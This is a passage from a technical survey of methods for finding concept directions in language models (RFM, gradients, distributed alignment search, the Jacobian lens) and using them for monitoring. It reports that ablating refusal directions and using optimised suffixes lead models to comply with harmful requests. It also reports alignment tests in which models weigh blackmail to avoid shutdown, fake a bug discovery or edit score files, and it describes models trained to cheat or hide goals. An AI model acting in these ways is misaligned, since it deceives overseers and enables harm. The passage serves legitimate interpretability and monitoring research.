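Testing whether a model responds to RFM directions requires changing its activations. Beaglehole and colleagues got models to translate by adding the vectors to the models' activations. They found this surprising, since a direction that separates English from Chinese text need not turn one into the other. Vectors computed without AGOP also worked. When Llama-3.1-8B translated into Mandarin, German and Spanish, vectors from RFM, linear and logistic regression, mean differences and principal components all received average ratings between 3.75 and 3.95 out of 4. RFM had an advantage in translating Python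 into JavaScript, where principal components produced no valid translations.

In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) compared steering vectors on 11 tasks in four models. With a fixed steering strength, mean differences had the highest average accuracy on two models and logistic probes on the other two. When a small learned function adjusted the strength at each token, RFM vectors did best on three models and tied with logistic probes on the fourth. These results make it hard to conclude that AGOP generally finds directions closer to the ones a model uses.

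### Monitoring benchmarks

Beaglehole and colleagues tested detection on public datasets with instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and used Llama-3.3-70B for some of the datasets. HaluEval and FAVA contain hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a language model. HaluEval-Wild contains six types of user queries that tend to induce hallucinations. AgentHarm covers harmful requests to AI agents, ToxicChat covers toxic messages, and TruthGen covers truthful and untruthful answers.

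Their monitor uses every layer of the model. At each layer, they train a detector, extract one or more concept directions from it, and project the activation onto each direction to get a score. A final detector, trained on the list of scores from all layers, makes the decision. A model with 32 layers and two directions per layer gives 64 scores. The layer detectors and the final detector can be of different kinds, so one can change the source of the directions while keeping the rest of the monitor fixed.

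The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In the "general" column, the directions come from HaluEval's question-answering data and are tested on its general queries.

| Directions from | Layers | Final detector | HaluEval | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | best one | none | 92.8 | 71.0 | 57.8 | 67.9 |
| Linear regression | best one | none | 92.0 | 78.6 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
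| RFM | best one | none | 91.6 | 82.0 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Logistic regression | all | logistic | 93.5 | 81.8 | 61.4 | 66.7 |
| Linear regression | all | linear | 92.9 | 84.0 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| RFM | all | linear | 93.7 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 63.7 |
| Linear regression | all | RFM | 92.9 | 83.5 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| RFM | all | RFM | 93.8 | 83.7 | 68.4 | 64.5 |

On HaluEval, the full RFM monitor beat the logistic one by only 0.3 points, 93.8% against 93.5%. In Gemma-2-9B, logistic regression did better, with 92.4% against 91.9% for RFM. On FAVA, RFM in Llama beat logistic regression by 7 points but linear regression by only 2.3. Each FAVA test set had just 100 examples, and the stated uncertainty is about 4 points, so the 2.3-point lead could be noise.

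FAVA is also hard in absolute terms. When asked directly whether each text contained a hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B detected none of the hallucinations but still scored 54.3%. A monitor that never flagged anything would score at least that much, so 68.4% is a modest improvement.

The comparison with logistic regression is also somewhat unfair. The researchers tuned the bandwidth and penalty for RFM and the penalty for linear regression, but left logistic regression on its default settings. Logistic regression may have done worse on FAVA partly because its penalty was badly chosen, so linear regression is the better baseline.

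All these monitors did much better on HaluEval than GPT-4o, which scored 65.2%. Training data probably explains as much of this gap as the use of activations does, since the monitors had learned from thousands of labelled HaluEval examples, while GPT-4o was prompted only with a question about each answer.

### AGOP and layer aggregation

Most of the improvement over a single-layer probe seems to come from combining layers. With linear regression throughout, using all layers instead of the best single layer raised accuracy by 0.9 points on HaluEval, 5.4 on the general queries and 3.5 on FAVA. Replacing the linear regression directions with RFM directions, while keeping all layers and a linear final detector, added a further 0.8, 0.6 and 2.3 points respectively.

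AGOP made a bigger difference when the monitor could read only one layer. On HaluEval's general queries, the best single layer gave 82.0% with RFM, 78.6% with linear regression and 71.0% with logistic regression. This suggests RFM's directions transferred better to the new queries, although combining layers removed almost all of the gap to linear regression. On HaluEval-Wild, combining layers made every method worse. Each test had only 50 examples, and the final detector may have had too little data for six categories. Two pairs of the combined results on this dataset are identical in accuracy, F1 score and uncertainty, so one should be cautious about small differences between the combined results.

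For harmful content, Beaglehole and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the monitor flags). The table compares the two sources of directions, again using all layers and a linear final detector.

| F1 score | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, linear regression | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.725 |
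| AgentHarm, RFM | 0.815 | 0.847 | 0.788 |
| ToxicChat, linear regression | 0.687 | 0.754 | 0.710 |
| ToxicChat, RFM | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.705 |
| TruthGen, linear regression | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.885 |
| TruthGen, RFM | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.888 |

RFM directions helped on AgentHarm, hurt on ToxicChat (though barely in Gemma) and made almost no difference on TruthGen. This monitor used only the top eigenvector at each layer and a linear final detector, so it could not use anything nonlinear that RFM had learned, which may explain the ToxicChat result. Using RFM as the final detector as well raised the score for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.645 to 0.722, but linear regression directions with the same final detector scored 0.729, so the improvement came from the final detector.

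### An independent comparison

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, found that linear probes were more accurate than RFM at detecting whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned environmental, social or governance matters. They tested four models, with 2,000 labelled sentences for each topic. The probes beat the better of two RFM scores in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by 0.5 to 10.4 percentage points. The probes had more training data in the main comparison, but they were still more accurate when both methods used the same sentences.

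However, the two monitors combined layers differently. The probe monitor trained a second-stage classifier to weight the layers. The RFM monitor measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept direction at each layer and weighted every layer equally. A layer that detected the concept poorly could therefore make the RFM score less accurate, while the probe monitor could give that layer little or no weight. The study is better evidence against this way of using RFM directions than against the directions themselves.

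It also shows that averaging the scores of the top five eigenvectors was less accurate than using the first alone in nine of the 12 combinations. A plain average gives the fifth eigenvector's score as much weight as the first's, even if the detector is far less sensitive to the fifth. Beaglehole and colleagues avoided this problem by training the final detector on the separate scores.

### Comparison with fine-tuned directions

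Hsu and colleagues tested how well directions learned by two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT, work as monitors. Both methods keep the model's original weights frozen and train a small addition, which LoRA applies to the weights and ReFT to the activations. In the simplest form of each method, the addition changes the activations along a single direction at each layer. They projected last-token activations onto these directions, RFM directions and random directions, and fitted a simple linear classifier to each score. They did this for 11 concepts, including positive sentiment, elaborate vocabulary and requests for C++ code.

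The results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the 11 concepts, were:

| Direction | Accuracy, average over layers | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 95.1% | 99.1% |
| LoRA | 71.9% | 93.3% |
| ReFT | 68.8% | 93.2% |
| Random | 66.5% | 90.1% |
| A single coordinate | 69.1% | 92.3% |

Chance was about 50%. Results were similar for the other three models, where RFM averaged between 93.0% and 97.2% across layers and the fine-tuned directions averaged between 68.2% and 74.4%.

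The high scores for random directions show that some of these tests were easy. If two groups of prompts differ strongly, their activations differ along many directions, and a random vector will usually overlap with some of them. Choosing the best of 32 layers then raises its accuracy considerably. An accuracy of 93% at the best layer is only about three points higher than a random direction's.

RFM's lead is large, but its directions came from 50 to 200 labelled prompts per concept, of the same kind as the test prompts. LoRA and ReFT learned from ten examples of desired outputs and never received concept labels. They were also at a disadvantage because the researchers tested the direction in which each method changes the activations, which need not be a good direction for detecting the concept. The comparison is not evidence that AGOP improves on logistic probes or mean differences, because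 it included neither, though both could have used the same labels.

The fine-tuned directions still steered the model well. On ten of the tasks, LoRA's steering accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.9%, compared with 74.6% for RFM directions at a fixed strength. LoRA was trained with gradients of the model's own prediction loss, whereas the RFM directions came from a detector's gradients. In this case, the directions from the model's own loss were better for steering but much worse for monitoring.

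## Directions from the gradients of the model's own output

Without any fine-tuning, researchers can also use a model's gradients to test a direction they already have, build a new one, or search for one that changes the output as intended when they add or remove it.

### Testing a direction

Suppose a probe or a mean difference has produced a direction $v$ of length 1. To test whether an output depends on it, one chooses a number $s(h)$ that the model computes from the activation $h$, such as the score of one word, and takes its slope along $v$:

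$$\nabla s(h)\cdot v = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{s(h+\epsilon v)-s(h)}{\epsilon}.$$

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) turned this slope into a test for image classifiers called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, they trained a linear classifier to tell striped pictures from random ones and took its weight vector as the direction. They then computed the slope of the zebra score along this direction for many zebra pictures. The TCAV score is the share of those pictures with a positive slope.

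Training a classifier to separate any two sets of pictures produces some vector, even if neither set has a theme. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier many times, typically 500, and discarded a concept unless its TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV paper tested the method on networks whose reliance on pictures and captions could be measured. The researchers wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, both reliance on the picture and its TCAV score rose as more of the captions were wrong. Fifty people also judged whether the picture or the caption mattered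 more by looking at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence. They were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The TCAV score ignores the size of the slopes. If the toy résumé screener used $s = 3q + 0.001g$, the TCAV score for gender would be 1, even though gender would barely affect the output. If it used $s = 3q + g(q-2)$, with half the applicants on each side of $q = 2$, the TCAV score would be 0.5, even though gender would affect the output for nearly every applicant.

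Fel and colleagues describe several other measures that keep the size and can serve as training penalties, including the four below. The last two columns show their values for a woman with $q = 2$, first along the gender direction and then along the experience direction for a screener that squares experience.

| Measure | Formula | Gender, $s = 3q + gq$ | Experience, $s = q^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
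| Gradient | $\nabla s(h)\cdot v$ | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | $(\nabla s(h)\cdot v)(h\cdot v)$ | −2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | $(h\cdot v)\int_0^1 \nabla s(h_\alpha)\cdot v\, d\alpha$ | −2 | 4 |
| Deletion | $s(h) - s(h_0)$ | −2 | 4 |

Here $h_\alpha = h - (1-\alpha)(h\cdot v)v$, so $h_0$ is the activation with the concept removed and $h_1$ is the original.

The gradient measures how the score would respond to a small change in gender, and it is 2 for both men and women. The other measures estimate what this applicant's own value contributed. Being a woman lowered her score from 6 to 4, a contribution of −2. Gradient times input treats the slope as constant all the way to zero, so it doubles the true contribution when the score is $q^2$. Integrated gradients average the slope along the way. Along a single direction, this equals the deletion effect exactly, by the fundamental theorem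 of calculus, so you can get the same number without a gradient by running the model with and without the component.

Deletion can test a state the model never reaches. If real activations always lie between 8 and 10 along $v$, for example, deletion still sets that coordinate to zero. Fel and colleagues also describe a shuffled version, which replaces the coordinate with its value from another example.

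If the score $s$ is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, and the inputs vary along $v$, each measure is zero on every input exactly when $s$ does not depend on $v$. If $s$ is nonlinear, one input is not enough to tell whether it depends on $v$. Fel and colleagues average the squared measure over many examples, so that positive and negative values cannot cancel.

### Building a direction from two words

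Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, build directions from model gradients, using texts in which one word reveals the concept. In one gender example, a sentence describes a man named Carl, and the next sentence begins with "he". They take the text $x$ before the pronoun and compare the factual word, "he", with an alternative, "she".

The loss for a word $y$ is $L(y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which is low when the model expects that word. They take the gradient of each loss with respect to $h$, the activation at the last token before the pronoun, and subtract:

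$$D = \nabla_h L(\text{he}) - \nabla_h L(\text{she}) = \nabla_h\big(\ell_{\text{she}} - \ell_{\text{he}}\big).$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the score the model gives to the word $y$ before converting scores to probabilities. The second equality holds because both losses contain the same normalising term, which cancels. So $D$ is the direction in which a small step most increases the score of "she" relative to "he" at that point in that text.

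They repeat this for many texts. If the original pronoun is "she", the two words swap roles and $D$ points the other way, so they flip its sign before averaging:

$$d = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N o_i D_i, \qquad o_i = \pm 1 .$$

This method is called contrastive activation gradient addition (CAGA). Averaging reduces the influence of details specific to individual texts, such as Carl and his tired colleagues, and keeps what the texts have in common.

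Contrastive gradient addition (CGA) follows the same steps but differentiates with respect to the model's weights, so it produces a change to the weights rather than a direction in activation space. For the eight largest of their ten models, Drechsel and Herbold kept only the top 1% of the entries in this change, which they selected using 16 examples.

GRADIEND also uses weight gradients, but it replaces the average with a small trained network. This network compresses a gradient $S$ into one number and predicts the difference $D$ from it:

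$$z = \tanh(w_e^\top S + b_e), \qquad \hat D = b_d + w_d z .$$

For the Carl text, $S$ is the gradient for "she". In other texts it is the gradient for "he", and the difference to predict has the opposite sign. Since all the information must pass through $z$, training tends to make $z$ encode which kind of word produced the gradient. The vector $w_d$, with a sign that depends on the desired gender, then gives the change to the weights. In the study's tests, gradient-based directions were generally better for steering and activation-based ones for detection.

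The gradients for "he" and "she" also differ earlier in the text than the activations do. The text before the pronoun is the same in both cases, so the activations there are identical. A mean difference in activations therefore has to come from the pronoun itself, but steering has to act before the model writes the pronoun.

The pair of words also substitutes for labels by identifying the concept. In the toy screener, the gradient of the hiring score mixed gender with experience, but the gradient of the greeting score, which contrasts "Mr" with "Ms", pointed along gender alone. Real word pairs rarely isolate one concept this well. For example, the choice between "he" and "she" also depends on which person the sentence is about, so $D$ can include directions for tracking people as well as for gender. It is hard to think of a suitable pair for deception because no two words generally separate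 a lie from an honest answer.

### Distributed alignment search

One can also start with an arbitrary direction and improve it by gradient descent until an intervention along it has the intended effect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method of this kind, distributed alignment search. It copies one component of an activation from a "source" input to a "base" input:

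$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)v .$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was in the base. The researchers specify in advance which output the model should give if $v$ carries the concept and nothing else. The loss is the negative log-probability of that output, and its gradient is used to adjust $v$ while the model's weights stay fixed. If the concept occupies several dimensions, the method learns several perpendicular directions together. Huang and colleagues used this method to locate the intermediate quantities behind their predictions of correctness.

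A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the direction matters. It answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the answer is "true" if the neurons add up to more than 1.8. The neurons are −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). Copying the value of the first input from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should change the answer to "true". But copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false". Copying the component along $v = (0.94, 0.34)$ gives 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the answer is "true".

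The method's success rate is the share of such exchanges that produce the specified output. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. In the network's first layer, the learned directions for the two equality judgments had a success rate of 100%, compared with 60% for a brute-force search over groups of individual neurons and 73% for the individual neurons closest to the learned directions.

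A perfect success rate does not guarantee that the directions represent the intended concept. In BERT, an older language model, the search found a set of directions that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", and exchanges along them worked every time. But a second search split the set almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so the directions represented the two words rather than the relation between them.

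Optimisation can also find some control in untrained networks. When Geiger and colleagues ran the search on them, it failed in small networks, but the success rate rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

With the original method, researchers must find the right number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number and applied it to the language model Alpaca. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form in which any learnable, invertible function can replace the rotation. If that function is nonlinear, the concept may no longer have one fixed direction that a monitor could use.

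### Optimised refusal directions

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues suggested that a single direction determines whether a model refuses a request. They estimated it as the mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and removing it led models to answer harmful requests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent. They started from a random vector $r$, kept the model fixed and minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

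- an ablation loss, which is low if the model answers harmful requests once $r$ has been removed at every layer;
- an addition loss, which is low if adding $r$ at one layer makes the model refuse harmless requests;
- a retain loss, which is low if removing $r$ leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

The optimised direction broke refusals about as well as the mean-difference direction when ablated, and better on average when subtracted from the activations. Removing the mean-difference direction lowered all seven models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. With the optimised direction, the drop was about 40% smaller on average, ranging from 10% smaller in Qwen 2.5 3B to 61% smaller in Qwen 2.5 14B. Gemma 2 2B's score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 with the mean-difference direction and to 51.4 with the optimised one.

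So some of the damage from removing the mean difference wasn't necessary for breaking refusals. This fits with the fact that mean differences tend to pick up more than the concept. But the retain loss rewards fewer side effects, and a mean difference has nothing comparable. The search for $r$ also depended on the mean difference, because Wollschläger and colleagues used that direction to generate the answers and refusals they trained $r$ on.

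They also found that more than one direction controls refusal. Every model they tested had sets of up to five perpendicular refusal directions. Any mixture of the directions in a set, with positive weights, also controlled refusal, though less reliably in larger sets. A refusal direction can even be perpendicular to the mean difference.

Perpendicular directions can still interact. Removing the new direction weakened the mean-difference direction in later layers, and vice versa. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore added a loss term that penalises such interactions, and still found several refusal directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together prevented refusals more often than removing the mean-difference direction.

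The researchers tested whether text can affect one of the new directions, since gradient descent might have found directions that no text would move. They optimised suffixes for harmful prompts to both suppress the direction and obtain a compliant answer. The suffixes greatly weakened the direction, and the model complied 36% of the time. Other effects of the suffixes may have contributed to this compliance, but the test shows that text can affect the direction. A monitor that reads only the mean difference could miss an attack that works this way.

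### What model gradients require

Each of these methods requires choosing an output, and the resulting direction applies only to that output. For example, a direction that switches "he" to "she" may have no effect on the model's hiring decisions. Wollschläger and colleagues used responses of about 30 tokens as targets, which lets researchers study behaviours that have no characteristic next word, but the direction can then depend on how those responses are worded. They generated separate targets for each model because models refuse in different styles.

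All the methods except deletion also need a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the activation. The backward pass requires access to the model's weights and enough memory to store the intermediate results.

Finally, a gradient predicts the effect of a real push only if the output is roughly linear nearby:

$$s(h + \alpha v) \approx s(h) + \alpha\, \nabla s(h)\cdot v .$$

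If $s = q^2$ and $q = 2$, this formula gives an increase in $s$ of 0.4 when $q$ rises by 0.1, close to the actual increase of 0.41. When $q$ rises by 2, the formula gives 8, but the actual increase is 12. The gradient can also be near zero where the output has levelled off (saturation), even though the concept has had its full effect.

Averaging gradients over many prompts also requires the gradients to point in similar directions, or they will largely cancel. Optimising a direction has weaker requirements, because it computes each gradient after making the change and so accounts for how the model responds to the change at full strength. But the same direction must work for prompts with very different activations.

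### Projecting activations or computing new gradients

A CAGA or refusal direction is a vector in activation space, so a monitor can project activations onto it with as little compute as onto a probe's weights. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this takes 4,096 multiplications per token at each layer.

However, projecting $h$ onto $D$ estimates how strongly the model favours "she" over "he" in its output, which may have little to do with whether the text is about a woman. If the layers above were exactly linear, the projection would equal $\ell_{\text{she}} - \ell_{\text{he}}$ up to a constant. Some kinds of monitoring need this estimate because it can reveal a leaning before the model has written anything.

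Drechsel and Herbold scored new texts in another way. They computed a new gradient $S$ for each text and measured its cosine similarity with the stored direction,

$$\frac{d\cdot S}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert S\rVert} .$$

This requires choosing a word and differentiating its loss. When Drechsel and Herbold tested this on labelled texts, they used the target word in each text. A monitor could instead use the word the model has just written.

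A weight gradient takes far more computation than an activation gradient at the last token. The activation gradient takes about as much as running one more token through the layers above, because earlier positions do not depend on that activation and the backward pass involves only one position. A weight gradient has to account for every position, because the same weights processed all of them. It takes roughly twice the computation of the forward pass, so checking a 1,000-token prompt adds about as much computation as reading 2,000 more tokens. The comparison also involves more numbers, since even 1% of the weights in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B is about 70 million values.

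New gradients can also show whether a particular decision depends on a concept, which a projection cannot. A monitor for the résumé screener could compute the slope of the hiring score along the gender direction for each applicant and flag large slopes. Kim and colleagues tried something similar with images that an attack had altered to make a network classify them as zebras. The pattern of TCAV scores differed from that for real zebras, even though the network classified both as zebras. The researchers suggested that such a difference could trigger an alert but doubted it would be enough for a defence.

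## The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens provides a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary. Researchers compute the model's gradients once, average them over many texts to get these directions, and can then read any activation by projecting it onto them. By contrast, a monitor that computes a new gradient for every decision needs a backward pass each time, and a direction built from a pair of words covers only one concept. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method does not depend on the theory of consciousness that the title alludes to.

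### From a Jacobian to a list of words

A small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at position $t$ and at every later position. To first order, a Jacobian describes each of these shifts. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over starting positions $t$, over affected positions $t'$, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from data similar to what models see in training:

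$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The result is one square matrix per layer, which replaces all the layers above. The model's own final normalisation and its unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final stream into a score for each token, then complete the readout:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

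Sorting these scores gives a ranked list of words. Apart from the normalisation, the score of a word $w$ is

$$u_w^\top J_\ell h_\ell = v_w^\top h_\ell, \qquad v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w ,$$

where $u_w$ is the word's row in $W_U$. So $v_w$ is a concept direction for that word.

Computing the matrices takes one backward pass per text for each coordinate of the final stream. A model with 4,096 coordinates therefore needs 4,096 passes per text, but each pass covers all layers. The method needs no labels, and ten texts were enough for it to outperform older lenses. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers took the derivative of the second-to-last layer's output because including the last layer sometimes made the word lists noisier.

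In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. Layer numbers run from 0 to 100 by depth. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens ranked none of the numbers 21, 42 and 49 highly. 21 reached the top of the list around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. The model never wrote the intermediate results 21 and 42, but the lens showed both in the order of the calculation steps.

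### Why the average matters

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes two things: what a concept generally disposes the model to say, and what the model is using the concept for in that prompt. Take a direction that represents spiders, and suppose that a small push along it raises the scores of two words by these invented amounts:

| Text | "spider" | "eight" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about how many legs the animal has | 0 | 3 |
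| A question about which animal it is | 3 | 0 |
| A story set in a cellar | 2 | 0 |
| A list of garden animals | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.75 |

If we used only the first text, we would conclude that this is a direction for the number eight. In the average, "spider" ranks above "eight", and with a thousand ordinary texts the effect on "eight" would nearly disappear, because few of them contain questions about legs. The texts don't have to mention spiders, because the Jacobian estimates what the model would become more likely to output if the activation contained slightly more of the concept.

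Averaging therefore favours directions whose effects are consistent. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested this on several open models by measuring whether a direction's effect persists across layers, later positions and contexts. The lens's directions were more consistent than random ones in every model. But the average matrix ignores the current prompt, so a word on the list may play no part in the model's next decision.

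### Comparison with the logit lens

The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies $W_U$ directly to a middle-layer activation. This is the same as setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, and it assumes that every layer represents words in the same coordinates as the final layer. The assumption is reasonable near the output, where the two lenses give almost the same lists, but less so in earlier layers.

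*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers give possible next words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word from layer 22 to layer 24.

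Gurnee and colleagues systematically compared the methods on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets. The advantage was modest for two-step factual questions and substantial for some other tasks, including planned rhymes and misspelled words. A third method, the tuned lens, did worse than both. It fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next word, so judging the methods by prediction would give the wrong ranking for finding intermediate concepts.

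The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens can be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses to look for answers that the Italian model Minerva-7B represents but does not give. In the middle-to-late layers, the Jacobian lens found 25 such cases and the logit lens found 21. In an example the study examined closely, the two lenses gave almost indistinguishable results from 64% of the model's depth onwards.

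### Swapping one word for another

A readout shows that a word's direction is present in the activation, and its construction shows that the direction affects outputs on average. Whether the model uses it in a particular prompt requires an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues swap two words $s$ and $t$ by exchanging the amounts of their directions in the activation:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [\,v_s\;\; v_t\,], \quad c = V^{+}h .$$

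The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the two amounts even though the directions are not perpendicular, and $\sigma$ swaps them. Everything perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After a swap of "spider" and "ant", it answers 6. The same kind of swap was tested on 50 two-step questions, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement became the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

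Swapping the animals took effect about 17 points earlier on the 100-point depth scale than swapping the answers, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the animal. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Swaps were less reliable for some kinds of concept. In a test with 16 question templates, such as those asking for a country's capital or language, the standard swap worked in 76 of 192 trials. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Failures were more common when the original word appeared only weakly in the lens. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or its directions for them may not match those of the number words.

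### The J-space and mean differences

The lens has one direction per token, and there are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few of the directions, usually at most 25, can produce with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space closest to it. These components typically account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

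They used this to test how much of a mean-difference direction the model uses. To build a direction for the hidden step in each of 90 two-step questions, they averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split this direction into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. In a second experiment, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They built directions from prompts like "Tell me about soccer", then split and swapped them in the same way.

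| What they swapped | Two-step questions: new answer ranks first | Naming a thought: new item ranks in top five |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 60% | 88% |
| J-space component of the mean difference | 61% | 59% |
| The remainder | 28% | 5% |

The J-space component accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance in the first experiment and 6–7% in the second. Holding the relevant J-space amounts at their original values reduced the remainder's effect to 6% in the first experiment and to zero in the second, so the remainder also seemed to act through the J-space.

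This is some of the best evidence that a mean difference can consist mostly of information that does not affect a given output. The experiments somewhat favour the lens, though, because they measure which word the model outputs, and the lens selects directions by their effect on words.

Swapping one lens direction for another can change some outputs and leave others unaffected. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it continued in Spanish. "Spanish" was present in the lens in both cases, so even a direction derived from the model's gradients can be present without affecting the task.

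Ablation gave similar results. At each token, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero on two-step questions but barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the unstated intermediate step in a two-step question changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction for the same word.

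### Alignment evaluations

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to look for reasoning that models do not write down. In one evaluation, Sonnet 4.5 runs a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens's list included "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. Early in the prompt, the list also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

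To find out whether this recognition affected its behaviour, they removed the directions of 28 tokens such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and its blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. So recognising the test was probably one reason the model behaved well, though it still declined to blackmail in most runs. The removal could also have worked by making these words harder to write, which may have changed the model's reasoning even if it still represented the idea of being tested.

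Other cases involved real misconduct during testing. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when it decided this and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another test, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

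A word list does not show whose deception the model is representing. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results, the list included "fake" and "fraud", because the model had correctly recognised the results as a trick. A monitor that flagged those words could not distinguish a model that detects fraud from one that commits it.

### Models trained to misbehave

The team also examined two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. The first was trained on synthetic documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, forced its response to begin with "I", and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" among the lens's top ten at that token. These words were common in the misaligned model and almost absent from a normal one. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed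 no sign of deception, which fits with the model misbehaving mainly on coding tasks.

However, the words were already common after the model had read the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, but the signal's presence alone could not show whether a model had learned to cheat or had only learned about cheating.

The second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score responses during training, and to hide this goal. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the Jacobian lens's top 25 words for this model even when it answered questions like "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal, and neither word appeared with the logit lens. The researchers knew which words to count because they knew the goal. An auditor who didn't know it would have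 to notice these two words in a list made up mostly of "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

### Tests as a detector

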